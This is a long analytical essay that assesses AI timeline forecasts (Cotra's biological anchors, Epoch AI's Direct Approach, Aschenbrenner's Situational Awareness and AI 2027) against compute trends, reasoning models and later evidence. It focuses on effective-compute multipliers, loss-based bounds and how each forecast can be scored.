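All these calculations express progress as a multiplier on FLOP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected that approach when Cotra's report came out. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expected new methods that no efficiency multiplier could describe, much as nobody in 1900 could have built an airplane at any price. Alexander replies that no such shift in methods has happened and that effective compute has tracked progress well.

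Reasoning models fall somewhere between these positions. The multiplier works tolerably on science questions but fails on ARC-AGI-1. Scores there had barely risen with pretraining before o3-preview, so extrapolating that trend gives an absurdly large multiplier. The right multiplier is 1 on the benchmarks where reasoning brought no improvement.

An average over such different tasks is reasonable for a forecast about AI in general but much less useful for a forecast about one capability. Whether AI "automates all cognitive tasks" depends on the tasks where it improves most slowly. A forecaster who takes a sixfold rate from tests dominated by mathematics and coding will be too optimistic about full automation if AI improves at half that speed on other work.

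The multiplier may also depend on the size of the training run. If a new method is worth a factor of 2 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 10 at 10^26, researchers who measure it in small experiments will underestimate how much it helps developers at the frontier. Crox similarly suggests that better algorithms might act more like an exponent on compute than a multiplier.

The scale also leaves out the extra inference compute that a reasoning gain requires. Davidson distinguishes between being able to perform a task and automating it. A reasoning gain can raise the share of tasks an AI can perform while reducing the number of copies available to automate them, because each copy uses more compute.

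Errors in the multiplier also compound. Suppose that a developer trained a model in 2026 with 10^27 physical FLOP, a level that GPT-6 Astra may have reached. To compare it with a forecast stated in 2020 algorithms, one has to multiply by six years of progress:

- at 3 times a year: 10^27 × 3^6 ≈ 7 × 10^29 effective FLOP
- at 6 times a year: 10^27 × 6^6 ≈ 5 × 10^31 effective FLOP

The first total is 14 times smaller than the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, and the second is almost 5 times larger. The base year also matters, because Davidson's summary states his 10^36 in terms of 2020 algorithms, whereas the interactive model that Crox used is set to 2022. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that two-year difference amounts to a factor of nine.

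### Verdicts by form of claim

Cotra estimated the minimum compute for a transformative model, so each anchor implies that a given amount of compute is both necessary and sufficient with 2020 algorithms. Nobody will ever spend 10^34 FLOP on those algorithms, so the only way to test either claim is to use effective compute.

The claim that 10^36 effective FLOP would be enough for full automation is untested. Even at the rate of six times a year, the 2026 model above is more than four orders of magnitude short of it. The short-horizon anchor is close to being tested. If that model is at 5 × 10^31 effective FLOP and is not transformative, it is evidence against a requirement as low as 10^31. At the slower rate, the model does not yet provide that evidence.

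Alexander thinks the test is over and the "seconds" anchor is ruled out, because METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has found that models can do tasks much longer than a few seconds. But METR measures length by how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience per piece of training feedback. She listed several ways a model trained over short horizons might handle long tasks, so success on tasks lasting hours fits the short-horizon anchor quite well.

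No model yet meets Cotra's standard of a roughly tenfold increase in economic growth, so nothing has refuted her figures as minimum requirements for training compute. Reasoning models make them easier to refute, because a developer might reach transformative capability with a modest training run and a very large amount of inference compute. Her formula would then have overstated the training compute needed. The same event would count less against Davidson, whose model allows inference compute to substitute for training compute.

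The forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year was too low. By Epoch AI's figures, physical compute alone grew that fast, so the forecast could be right only if algorithms had not improved at all. This conclusion doesn't depend on any disputed multiplier.

Median forecasts of 2053 and 2043 for transformative AI can't be proved wrong in 2026, and a probabilistic forecast also allows for earlier dates. By Alexander's account, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast, so transformative AI around 2030 would be strong evidence against her distribution. A date near 2040 would be within the ordinary range of error.

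Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, suggests treating the forecast as an upper bound, meaning that transformative AI will probably arrive by the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized model. Faster algorithms and reasoning models both bring the date forward, so neither counts against this claim. The claim would fail if developers could afford the compute and transformative AI still didn't arrive.

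## The Direct Approach: a compute bound derived from prediction loss

Cotra's estimate depended on how a brain's computation compares with a training run. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to avoid that comparison. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from the measured relation between training compute and how well a language model predicts text. They use this relation to estimate how much compute a model needs before an expert judge can no longer tell its work from a person's.

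"The Direct Approach" objects that Cotra's framework has many free variables and forecasts only human-level AI, so nobody can check it against earlier milestones. Its own method applies to any task that consists of producing a sequence, such as chess moves or computer code, so researchers can test the method on easy tasks first.

### From prediction loss to a judge

A model's loss is its average surprise at each token of human text, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Barnett and Besiroglu took their scaling law from the Chinchilla paper:

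L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, because human text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is that from using finite data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments.

The excess loss, L − E, also measures how easy it is to tell the model's text from human text. It equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets if they know the exact probabilities of both kinds of text. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats of evidence. One judgment in ten is wrong, which lowers the average evidence to (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.20 ≈ 1.76 nats.

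Human judges are slower, so the method multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor s:

k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's k-performance. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognize a chess model, the model can go undetected in almost any single game, so they infer that it plays at about grandmaster level.

### A worked example

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the task, because AI that could write them as well as scientists do would probably be transformative. An average paper has 8.4 pages. At 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token, that is 5,600 tokens. An internal poll put the median slowdown at 53.1. The model therefore needs an excess loss of at most

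1.76 × 53.1 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0167 nats per token.

Epoch AI's constants are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer with a budget of C = 6ND chooses the best N and D, the excess loss is

L − E ≈ 716 × (C/6)^(−0.1535).

Setting this equal to 0.0167 gives C ≈ 9 × 10^30 FLOP, for a model with 36 trillion parameters and about 4 × 10^16 training tokens, some 30,000 times as many as Chinchilla had. By the same formulas, a judge would need only about 400 tokens to recognize Chinchilla's own writing. (The Chinchilla paper gives A as 406.4, which would raise the answer to 2 × 10^31.)

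The exponent of 0.1535 is small, so modest changes in the inputs cause large changes in the compute. Doubling the required length multiplies the compute by about 90. The table varies only the slowdown, using the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution.

| Slowdown | Compute for a 5,600-token paper |
|---|---|
| 9.84 | 5 × 10^35 FLOP |
| 53.1 | 9 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 290 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

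Epoch AI's range for the required length is also centered at about 21,000 tokens, well above the length of one paper. At the median slowdown, that length gives 5 × 10^34 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by having volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Until someone does this, the result depends mostly on a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

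### What the upper bound commits its authors to

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. A model can also be that competent and still be easy to distinguish, as when a Go program plays superbly in a style no person would use. Copying experts closely enough to fool a judge should therefore be at least as hard as matching their results. An outside assessment, *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), likewise describes indistinguishability as a sufficient but not necessary sign of human-level ability.

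The bound therefore states a sufficient condition, and a method that needs less compute cannot refute it. Suppose a developer uses RL and long reasoning to build an AI scientist with 10^28 FLOP. It could still be true that 9 × 10^30 FLOP would have been enough by imitation alone. But the bound would have been 900 times higher than the compute actually used, so it would have been of little use for predicting when the AI scientist would arrive.

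The clearest evidence against the bound would be a well-run pretraining run of that size, on suitable data, whose model still couldn't do the work. It would also count against the bound if the loss stopped following the scaling law, or if a model fooled expert judges while getting the science wrong. No run is large enough yet to test the central example. A 2026 model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be equivalent to one trained with 3 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, if efficiency has improved three- to sixfold a year. Frontier developers have already passed the lowest figure in the table, 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, without producing transformative AI. This is some evidence against a slowdown as high as 290, though they did not train their models specifically to imitate scientists.

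Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" but thought it was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement while autoregressive deep learning, in which a model generates one token after another, remained the dominant approach. Evidence that the requirement is far lower could refute this claim, which covers reasoning models because they also generate text this way. The claim is hard to score because the bounds in the table span almost ten orders of magnitude, and it is unclear which of them the true requirement should be close to.

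Epoch AI then turned the bound into an estimate for its interactive forecasting model. It moved every value toward 10^25 FLOP by shrinking the distance in orders of magnitude to 5/7 of its original size, which lowers 9 × 10^30 FLOP to 1.8 × 10^29. The adjustment, made before reasoning models existed, was a rough allowance for methods that need less compute. Because the adjusted figure is an estimate and not an upper bound, evidence that less compute is enough can count against a forecast that uses it.

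### Better answers without better prediction

RL for reasoning rewards correct answers, whether or not they resemble what people write. Suppose that people who solve a certain problem use two methods equally often. A base model uses each method correctly 10% of the time and fails the other 80%. After RL, it uses the first method 98% of the time and the second 0.1%, and fails 1.9%. Its success rate has risen from 20% to about 98%, but so has its average surprise at a human solution:

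- before RL: −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 nats
- after RL: 0.5 × (−ln 0.98) + 0.5 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 3.46 nats

A judge who reads the model's answers will catch far fewer mistakes, but the Direct Approach's formula implies that the model has become easier to detect. This is wrong because loss measures how little probability the model assigns to human text, whereas k-performance concerns a judge reading the model's text. The two measures nearly agree when a model closely imitates human writing, as the method assumes, but RL can move a model away from that.

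There is some indirect evidence that this happens in practice. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked perplexity, which rises with loss, during RL on problems with checkable answers. The base model's original solutions became less likely under the trained model, whether they were right or wrong. The evidence is indirect because those solutions came from a model, while the Direct Approach's scaling law concerns human text.

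A defender of the method could reply that RL only made an existing ability reliable, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments left that possibility open. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the answers RL-trained models gave were already likely under their base models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that post-training brought genuine gains on synthetic tasks only when pretraining had established the basic reasoning steps.

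Even if the defender is right, pretraining alone may need a great deal of compute to make the ability reliable. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves that this can happen in a simplified model. When fewer than a third of the training examples show the full reasoning, a model trained only on next-token prediction has difficulty learning the task. RL then brings it to perfect accuracy in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of examples with full reasoning. A bound based on pretraining alone would be far too high for such a task.

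The gap between loss and success depends on what RL rewards. *RLP* (2025) describes a form of RL during pretraining that rewards a chain of thought for making the next token easier to predict. If developers adopted it widely, reasoning and prediction could improve together again, but the loss would then depend on how long the model thinks before each token.

### What pretraining loss still predicts

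In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess for the most direct experiment on loss and reasoning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on examples that set out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. The RL experiments covered four model sizes and 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

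At a fixed amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first attempt. The rank correlation was 0.93 in size at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 would mean that loss ordered the models perfectly. Loss predicted success after a lot of RL better than it predicted success before any. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined these results in one formula:

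success = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The functions f and g are fitted to the data.

The first term supports the idea behind the Direct Approach, because pretraining loss is still a good guide to how capable a model can become. Barnett and Besiroglu's method omits the second term. Two copies of one pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, but the copy that gets more RL solves more puzzles. A forecaster therefore can't match a given level of competence to a single loss without also specifying the RL compute.

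Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics. Both experiments used small models, and their straight-line formula fails once the models approach the maximum score on a test. The results are good evidence about relative performance under one recipe, but we can't derive a new FLOP figure for transformative AI from them.

Loss is also a poor guide to task success in some cases. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured how often at least one of N attempts succeeded. This success rate sometimes fell during training while the loss kept improving. They argue that success depends on coverage, or whether the model gives good answers enough probability to turn up within N attempts. Because loss is an average, it can improve through gains on common answers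 while rare but important ones become too unlikely to find. Shen and colleagues compared models with a wide range of pretraining and measured success on single attempts, which probably explains why loss was a much better guide in their experiment.

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had tested their method empirically, and suggested comparing its bounds for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go with the compute actually used to master each game. The chess experiment provides most of what such a test requires, but Shen and colleagues did not measure how many moves a judge needs to recognize a model.

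### Later views and the forecast dates

Neither author appears to have published a reassessment of the Direct Approach since reasoning models arrived. Barnett discussed these models in a February 2025 essay for Epoch AI, where he wrote that RL has much greater potential than pretraining on human data to take models beyond human performance. He gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove arbitrary theorems better than top mathematicians, and expected that AI would take longer to use ordinary computer software reliably. How closely a model imitates human text would be a poor measure of such uneven abilities.

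*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's next large model, simulates the economic effects of automation. It takes its compute requirement for full automation, 10^36.5 effective FLOP, from Cotra rather than from the Direct Approach. Unlike the Direct Approach, it also lets inference compute replace training compute. By default, two orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, up to a limit of five orders of magnitude of inference. That can cut the training requirement by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316. The same allowance would reduce the 9 × 10^30 FLOP in the worked example to about 3 × 10^28.

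Epoch AI's interactive model of the Direct Approach estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the adjusted compute requirement with projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. In the model's last published version, the chance of arrival reaches 10% in 2025 and 57% by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presented these numbers as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' overall view.

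The dates depend heavily on inputs unrelated to loss. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported an earlier default median of 2036. She replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

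Only the spending input can be checked now. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its projected growth in spending on the largest training run to 146–246% a year. From its figure of $61 million for 2023, that growth implies about $370–730 million in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of around $500 million for Grok 4 is within that range. The previous assumption of 34–91% a year would have implied $110–220 million.

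The arrival dates can't yet be usefully scored. Transformative AI did not arrive by 2025, but the model had given only a 10% chance that it would. The 57% forecast can be scored after 2030. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the forecast's squared error will be 0.57², or 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If transformative AI arrives around 2029 through heavy use of RL, the date will have been right, but that would not confirm the argument from prediction loss. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* makes a related forecast, a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, which will stay open until transformative AI arrives or 2043 begins.

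## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: forecasts that allowed for reasoning models

Two widely read forecasts allowed for methods other than pretraining. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, treated longer reasoning as a separate category three months before OpenAI announced o1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when reasoning models were already on the market. *AI 2027* included RL in the training compute of its fictional models.

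The success of reasoning models therefore doesn't contradict either forecast. But both are hard to test, because Aschenbrenner gave no number for the category that includes reasoning, and the companies that could confirm the figures in *AI 2027* don't publish their training compute.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, measured progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he took two trends from Epoch AI's data. The physical compute used to train frontier models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency was growing at about the same rate. He added up the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4, then estimated the gains from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

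| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

His separate estimates of 2 for algorithms and 2 to 3 for compute add up to 4 to 5, so his best guess of 5 is at the top of that range. It fits the yearly trends better, since they would add about 4.8 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027.

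Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform the best experts in a field. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he guessed that a training cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. He estimated that $100 billion would buy roughly 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. His main forecast, though, combines the claim that each order of magnitude of effective compute reliably improves models with a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow.

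The forecast of physical compute is the easiest part to check. In the chapter on clusters, Aschenbrenner started the trend in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP gives about 5.8 × 10^26 by July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, which has the largest public estimate of training compute for a 2025 model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend was close for the largest run, but about ten times too high for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later.

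His hardware forecasts are less certain to hold. He expected the largest training cluster to have the computing power of about a million H100 chips by around 2026. OpenAI reported using more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, which are equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. That minimum is a quarter of his figure, though OpenAI's actual number may be higher and another company may have a larger cluster.

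### How he converted inference into pretraining

Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. A person who had to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and he thought developers were restricting their models in much the same way. He counted RL from human feedback, chain of thought, tools, longer context and scaffolding as unhobbling. Scaffolding is software that prompts a model to plan, attempt and criticize its work in separate steps.

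He gave some measurements of these gains. Human raters liked the answers of a small model trained on human feedback as much as those of a model over 100 times larger without that training. He estimated that chain of thought was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on math and reasoning problems. METR found that GPT-4's success rate on a set of agent tasks rose from 5% with the base model to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding.

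These figures come from different tasks and can't simply be multiplied together. Aschenbrenner called unhobbling the hardest category to quantify and difficult to put on the same scale as the other two, but he guessed that its gains were about as large. His main chart shows only the growth of base models, and he gave no yearly rate for unhobbling.

He did attempt a conversion for longer inference. By his estimate, GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in one chain of thought. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, he translated longer chains into working time:

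| Tokens the model can use | Equivalent human work | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | a few minutes | starting point |
| Thousands | half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | a workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | several months | 4 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner then applied Jones's result for the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more inference compute would replace about 3.3 of training compute, which he rounded to 3. He concluded that if developers could get models to use millions of tokens well, the gain might equal a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

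The conversion holds only if models learn to use the extra tokens and the rate from Hex applies to language models. On the first condition, he suggested that a small amount of RL might teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for solutions. OpenAI trained o1 in much the same way. By December 2024, o3-preview was using about 56,000 tokens in each attempt at an ARC-AGI puzzle, which put it two rows down his table within six months.

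Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides a rough check on Aschenbrenner's ratio of 4 to 3, which was derived from a board game. With extended thinking, the model wrote about 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor. By Aschenbrenner's ratio, that is equivalent to 20^0.75 to 60^0.75, or about 9 to 22, times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI's central estimate was about 10 times, so the ratio gave a reasonable answer for science and math questions, but nobody has shown that it still holds at millions of tokens.

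### Whether a category without a number helps

Treating unhobbling as its own category made the forecast more accurate about the kind of progress to expect. Aschenbrenner described an agent that could work alone on long projects and told readers not to picture a larger chatbot, which is what extending the pretraining trend alone would have suggested for 2025. He also thought such an agent might not need a much better base model than GPT-4. GPT-5 supports this, since OpenAI probably made it with only a few times GPT-4's training compute.

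The same category makes the overall forecast harder to refute. He did not say how much unhobbling has to contribute, so a shortfall or surplus in effective compute can always be balanced against it:

| Effective compute by the end of 2027 | AI can do an AI researcher's job | AI cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| grows by about 5 OOMs | both parts were as expected | unhobbling fell short |
| grows by much less | unhobbling gave more than expected | base models were too weak |

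Aschenbrenner named several of these outcomes. He wrote that developers might be stuck with expert chatbots if unhobbling didn't go far enough, and that unlocking longer inference might bring AGI sooner than he expected. He was candid about his uncertainty, but this means no outcome in the table counts against his view that capability follows from effective compute plus unhobbling. The outcomes in the right-hand column count only against his date, and only moderately, because he had called 2027 plausible, not certain.

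The categories also overlap. Aschenbrenner counted RL as unhobbling when it teaches a model to reason at length. He also discussed RL as a solution to the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful internet text. He compared this use of RL to the stage in which AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and said that getting past the data wall would let base models keep growing. RL on math problems both teaches long reasoning and helps with the shortage of text, so a forecaster could count its benefit in either category or, by mistake, in both.

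His estimate for algorithms, half an order of magnitude a year, is about a threefold annual gain, which matches the rate Epoch AI measured before reasoning models. The match is little evidence that he was right, because he took his number from that research. Newer estimates of about sixfold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude, would make his look too low, but part of the difference comes from reasoning gains, which belong to the category he left unmeasured.

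The forecast would be much easier to judge if he had given even a wide range for unhobbling, such as one to three orders of magnitude by 2027 on a named set of tasks. His figures for physical compute and his date can each be scored separately, but neither score would show whether he combined them correctly.

### FLOP figures for fictional models

*AI 2027* follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, through a series of models. It puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025, Agent-0, is trained with 10^27 FLOP, and Agent-1, which the company is then developing internally, with 4 × 10^27. OpenBrain's new datacenters will be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP, which would take 150 days according to a note to the scenario. *AI 2027* describes 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times more than GPT-4's compute, but by its own figures it is 500 times. A later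 model, Agent-2, uses a thousand times GPT-4's compute, at 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, derived these figures from the supply of chips. He estimated the world's stock of AI chips in H100 equivalents, the leading company's share of that stock, and the fraction of its share that the company would use for training. For Agent-0 he assumed a stock of 10 million, a share of 6% and 40% for training, which gives 240,000 H100 equivalents. The table shows the same calculation for three models, with each H100 assumed to achieve 30% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second.

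| Model | Training period | H100s used for training | Calculated FLOP | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 240,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 650,000 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 1.9 million | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |

The calculation assumes that each model gets all of the company's training compute for the period. Companies actually divide their compute among several models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and its o-series. Dean's figure for any single model could therefore be too high even if the estimates of chips and budgets were right.

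Dean's FLOP figures cover the whole final training run, including post-training, so reasoning models need no separate category. He expected pretraining and post-training to take equal shares of training compute in 2025, and post-training to take 90% by early 2027. He counted the generation of synthetic training data separately, at 20% of the company's compute, half as much as training. Including it would raise Agent-0's total to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

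The rule becomes difficult to apply to the scenario's 2027 models, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day on data from the previous day's version and never finishes training it. Dean lists the next models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, as additions of 10^28 FLOP each, because he expected the company to keep training the large model from 2026 instead of starting again. Anyone comparing such a model with a forecast would have to choose a cutoff date for counting its training compute.

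On public estimates, Agent-0's figure was probably too high for 2025. Grok 3, released that February, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used an estimated half of Agent-0's figure, and GPT-5 about a twentieth. The Grok 4 comparison isn't conclusive, because even Epoch AI's narrowest interval, a factor of 3 either way, would extend to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above Agent-0's figure.

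Agent-1's training compute of 4 × 10^27 operations also looks too high for a model that OpenBrain releases in early 2026. OpenAI announced a minimum of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would need about 465 days to do that many operations at 40% of peak speed. Astra's unofficial profile dates its pretraining to the seven months before July, when those GPUs would have done about 1.8 × 10^27. OpenAI may have used many more GPUs, so Astra's total could be higher, but Astra still came out more than half a year after Agent-1 does in the scenario.

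### The authors' grades for 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the project's scenario with events. It gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reach $500 billion two months after publication, but OpenAI took about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

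| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | well above GPT-4.5 | probably not much above GPT-4.5 |

Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the arrival of coding agents that work with little supervision.

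The AI Futures Project found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. It had no published figures for that run, so its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger one than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, AI 2027's figure for Agent-0 was about 2 to 8 times too high. The project stresses that its uncertainty is extremely wide. An undisclosed run of 10^27 FLOP would put the prediction nearly on schedule, while no growth after GPT-4.5 would give it a pace close to zero.

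Outsiders also can't be sure where one training run ends and the next begins. The authors think GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. In that case, OpenAI pretrained the model once and spent most of the later compute on post-training. That would fit the scenario's description of models that companies keep updating, but it would make the scenario's FLOP figures harder to score.

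Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern compute. The mean pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives compute much less weight and produces results between 58% and 66%. They consider compute less central to tracking AI progress than the other categories because most of their uncertainty about dates concerns how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track capability directly.

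This choice gave the forecast a lower grade than equal weights would have. It also means that the 65% reflects benchmarks, revenue and research speed more than compute, so the grade is weak evidence about whether the forecast had the right relation between compute and capability.

They used the 65% to adjust their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence spans 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes that every part of the scenario slows down equally. They then allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

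Even the later period fits what AI 2027 originally said. AI 2027 described its 2027 events as roughly a median guess but considered progress up to about five times slower or faster plausible. The forecasters later clarified that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is evidence that the most likely year was too early, but it is weak evidence against a forecast with that much uncertainty.

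### Setting the scale by capability

The adjustment for slower compute growth came from the AI Futures Model, which the group introduced in late 2025. Effective compute still drives progress in this model, but the group no longer tries to derive from theory how capable an AI system with a given amount of it should be. Instead, they set the relation mainly from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%.

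In outline, a forecaster using this method matches past time horizons to estimates of effective compute at the same dates. The forecaster then decides what time horizon an AI needs to automate coding, and projects effective compute forward to find when it will reach the corresponding level. If a new form of RL makes models much better at long tasks, the measured time horizons rise and the forecast date moves earlier, without the forecaster having to work out how much pretraining the new method is equivalent to.

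This repairs the main weakness that reasoning models exposed in older forecasts, but it has a cost. Suppose that time horizons double three times a year and that automating coding needs 12 more doublings. One forecaster believes effective compute is growing by 1 order of magnitude a year, and another believes it is growing by 1.5:

| | Growth of 1 OOM a year | Growth of 1.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
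| Doublings for each OOM | 3 | 2 |
| OOMs needed for 12 doublings | 4 | 6 |
| Time needed at steady growth | 4 years | 4 years |
| Time needed if yearly growth falls by 0.3 OOMs after two years | 4.9 years | 4.5 years |

The forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 about the effective compute required but predict the same date. If growth stays steady, the arrival of automated coding after four years would confirm both forecasts equally, so it couldn't show which requirement was right or whether effective compute was the cause. Any quantity that had grown steadily over the same years, such as the number of AI researchers, could replace effective compute in the calculation.

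An index whose level comes from measured capability therefore can't independently test whether compute predicts capability. The events of 2025 show how easily such an index can be adjusted to fit a surprising result. By the authors' best guess, the largest training run hardly grew that year, yet time horizons kept pace with a central version of their earlier forecast. Forecasters using this kind of model can attribute the gains to RL or better algorithms, and they may well be right. But if the only evidence for that algorithmic progress is the rise in time horizons, the same explanation would have fit any rise.

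Researchers can get independent evidence by estimating algorithmic efficiency from retraining experiments like Hernandez and Brown's, which don't use time horizons. They could also fit the relation between effective compute and time horizons on data up to a certain date, then predict later time horizons from later estimates of compute. A slowdown in compute growth would provide the best test, because the two forecasters in the table begin to disagree when growth slows. Even then, their dates differ by only about four months, which would be hard to detect among the other uncertainties.

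AI 2027's defense is that it is trying to forecast dates. For that purpose it doesn't matter much whether automated coding needs 4 or 6 more orders of magnitude, because the error cancels as long as the trend continues. This is a good defense, and Cotra's experience supports it. Her dates were late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, an error that measurements of capability would have exposed within a few years. But a forecast that is accurate only about dates is little help in predicting what a model trained with 10^27 FLOP will be able to do.

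Forecasting from capability also depends on choosing the right measure and trajectory. The AI Futures Project reports that METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than a central trajectory from its April 2025 model (1.04 times the pace), but much more slowly than the curve it originally published, which contained an error (0.66 times the pace).

Time horizons will also become harder to measure as AI improves, so the authors plan to track coding productivity and company revenue as well. The evidence on productivity is mixed so far. In METR's randomized trial, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but in a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding output. The trial measured time directly but tested older tools, while the survey relied on people's impressions. Revenue is easier to observe, but it also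 depends on prices and how quickly customers adopt a product.

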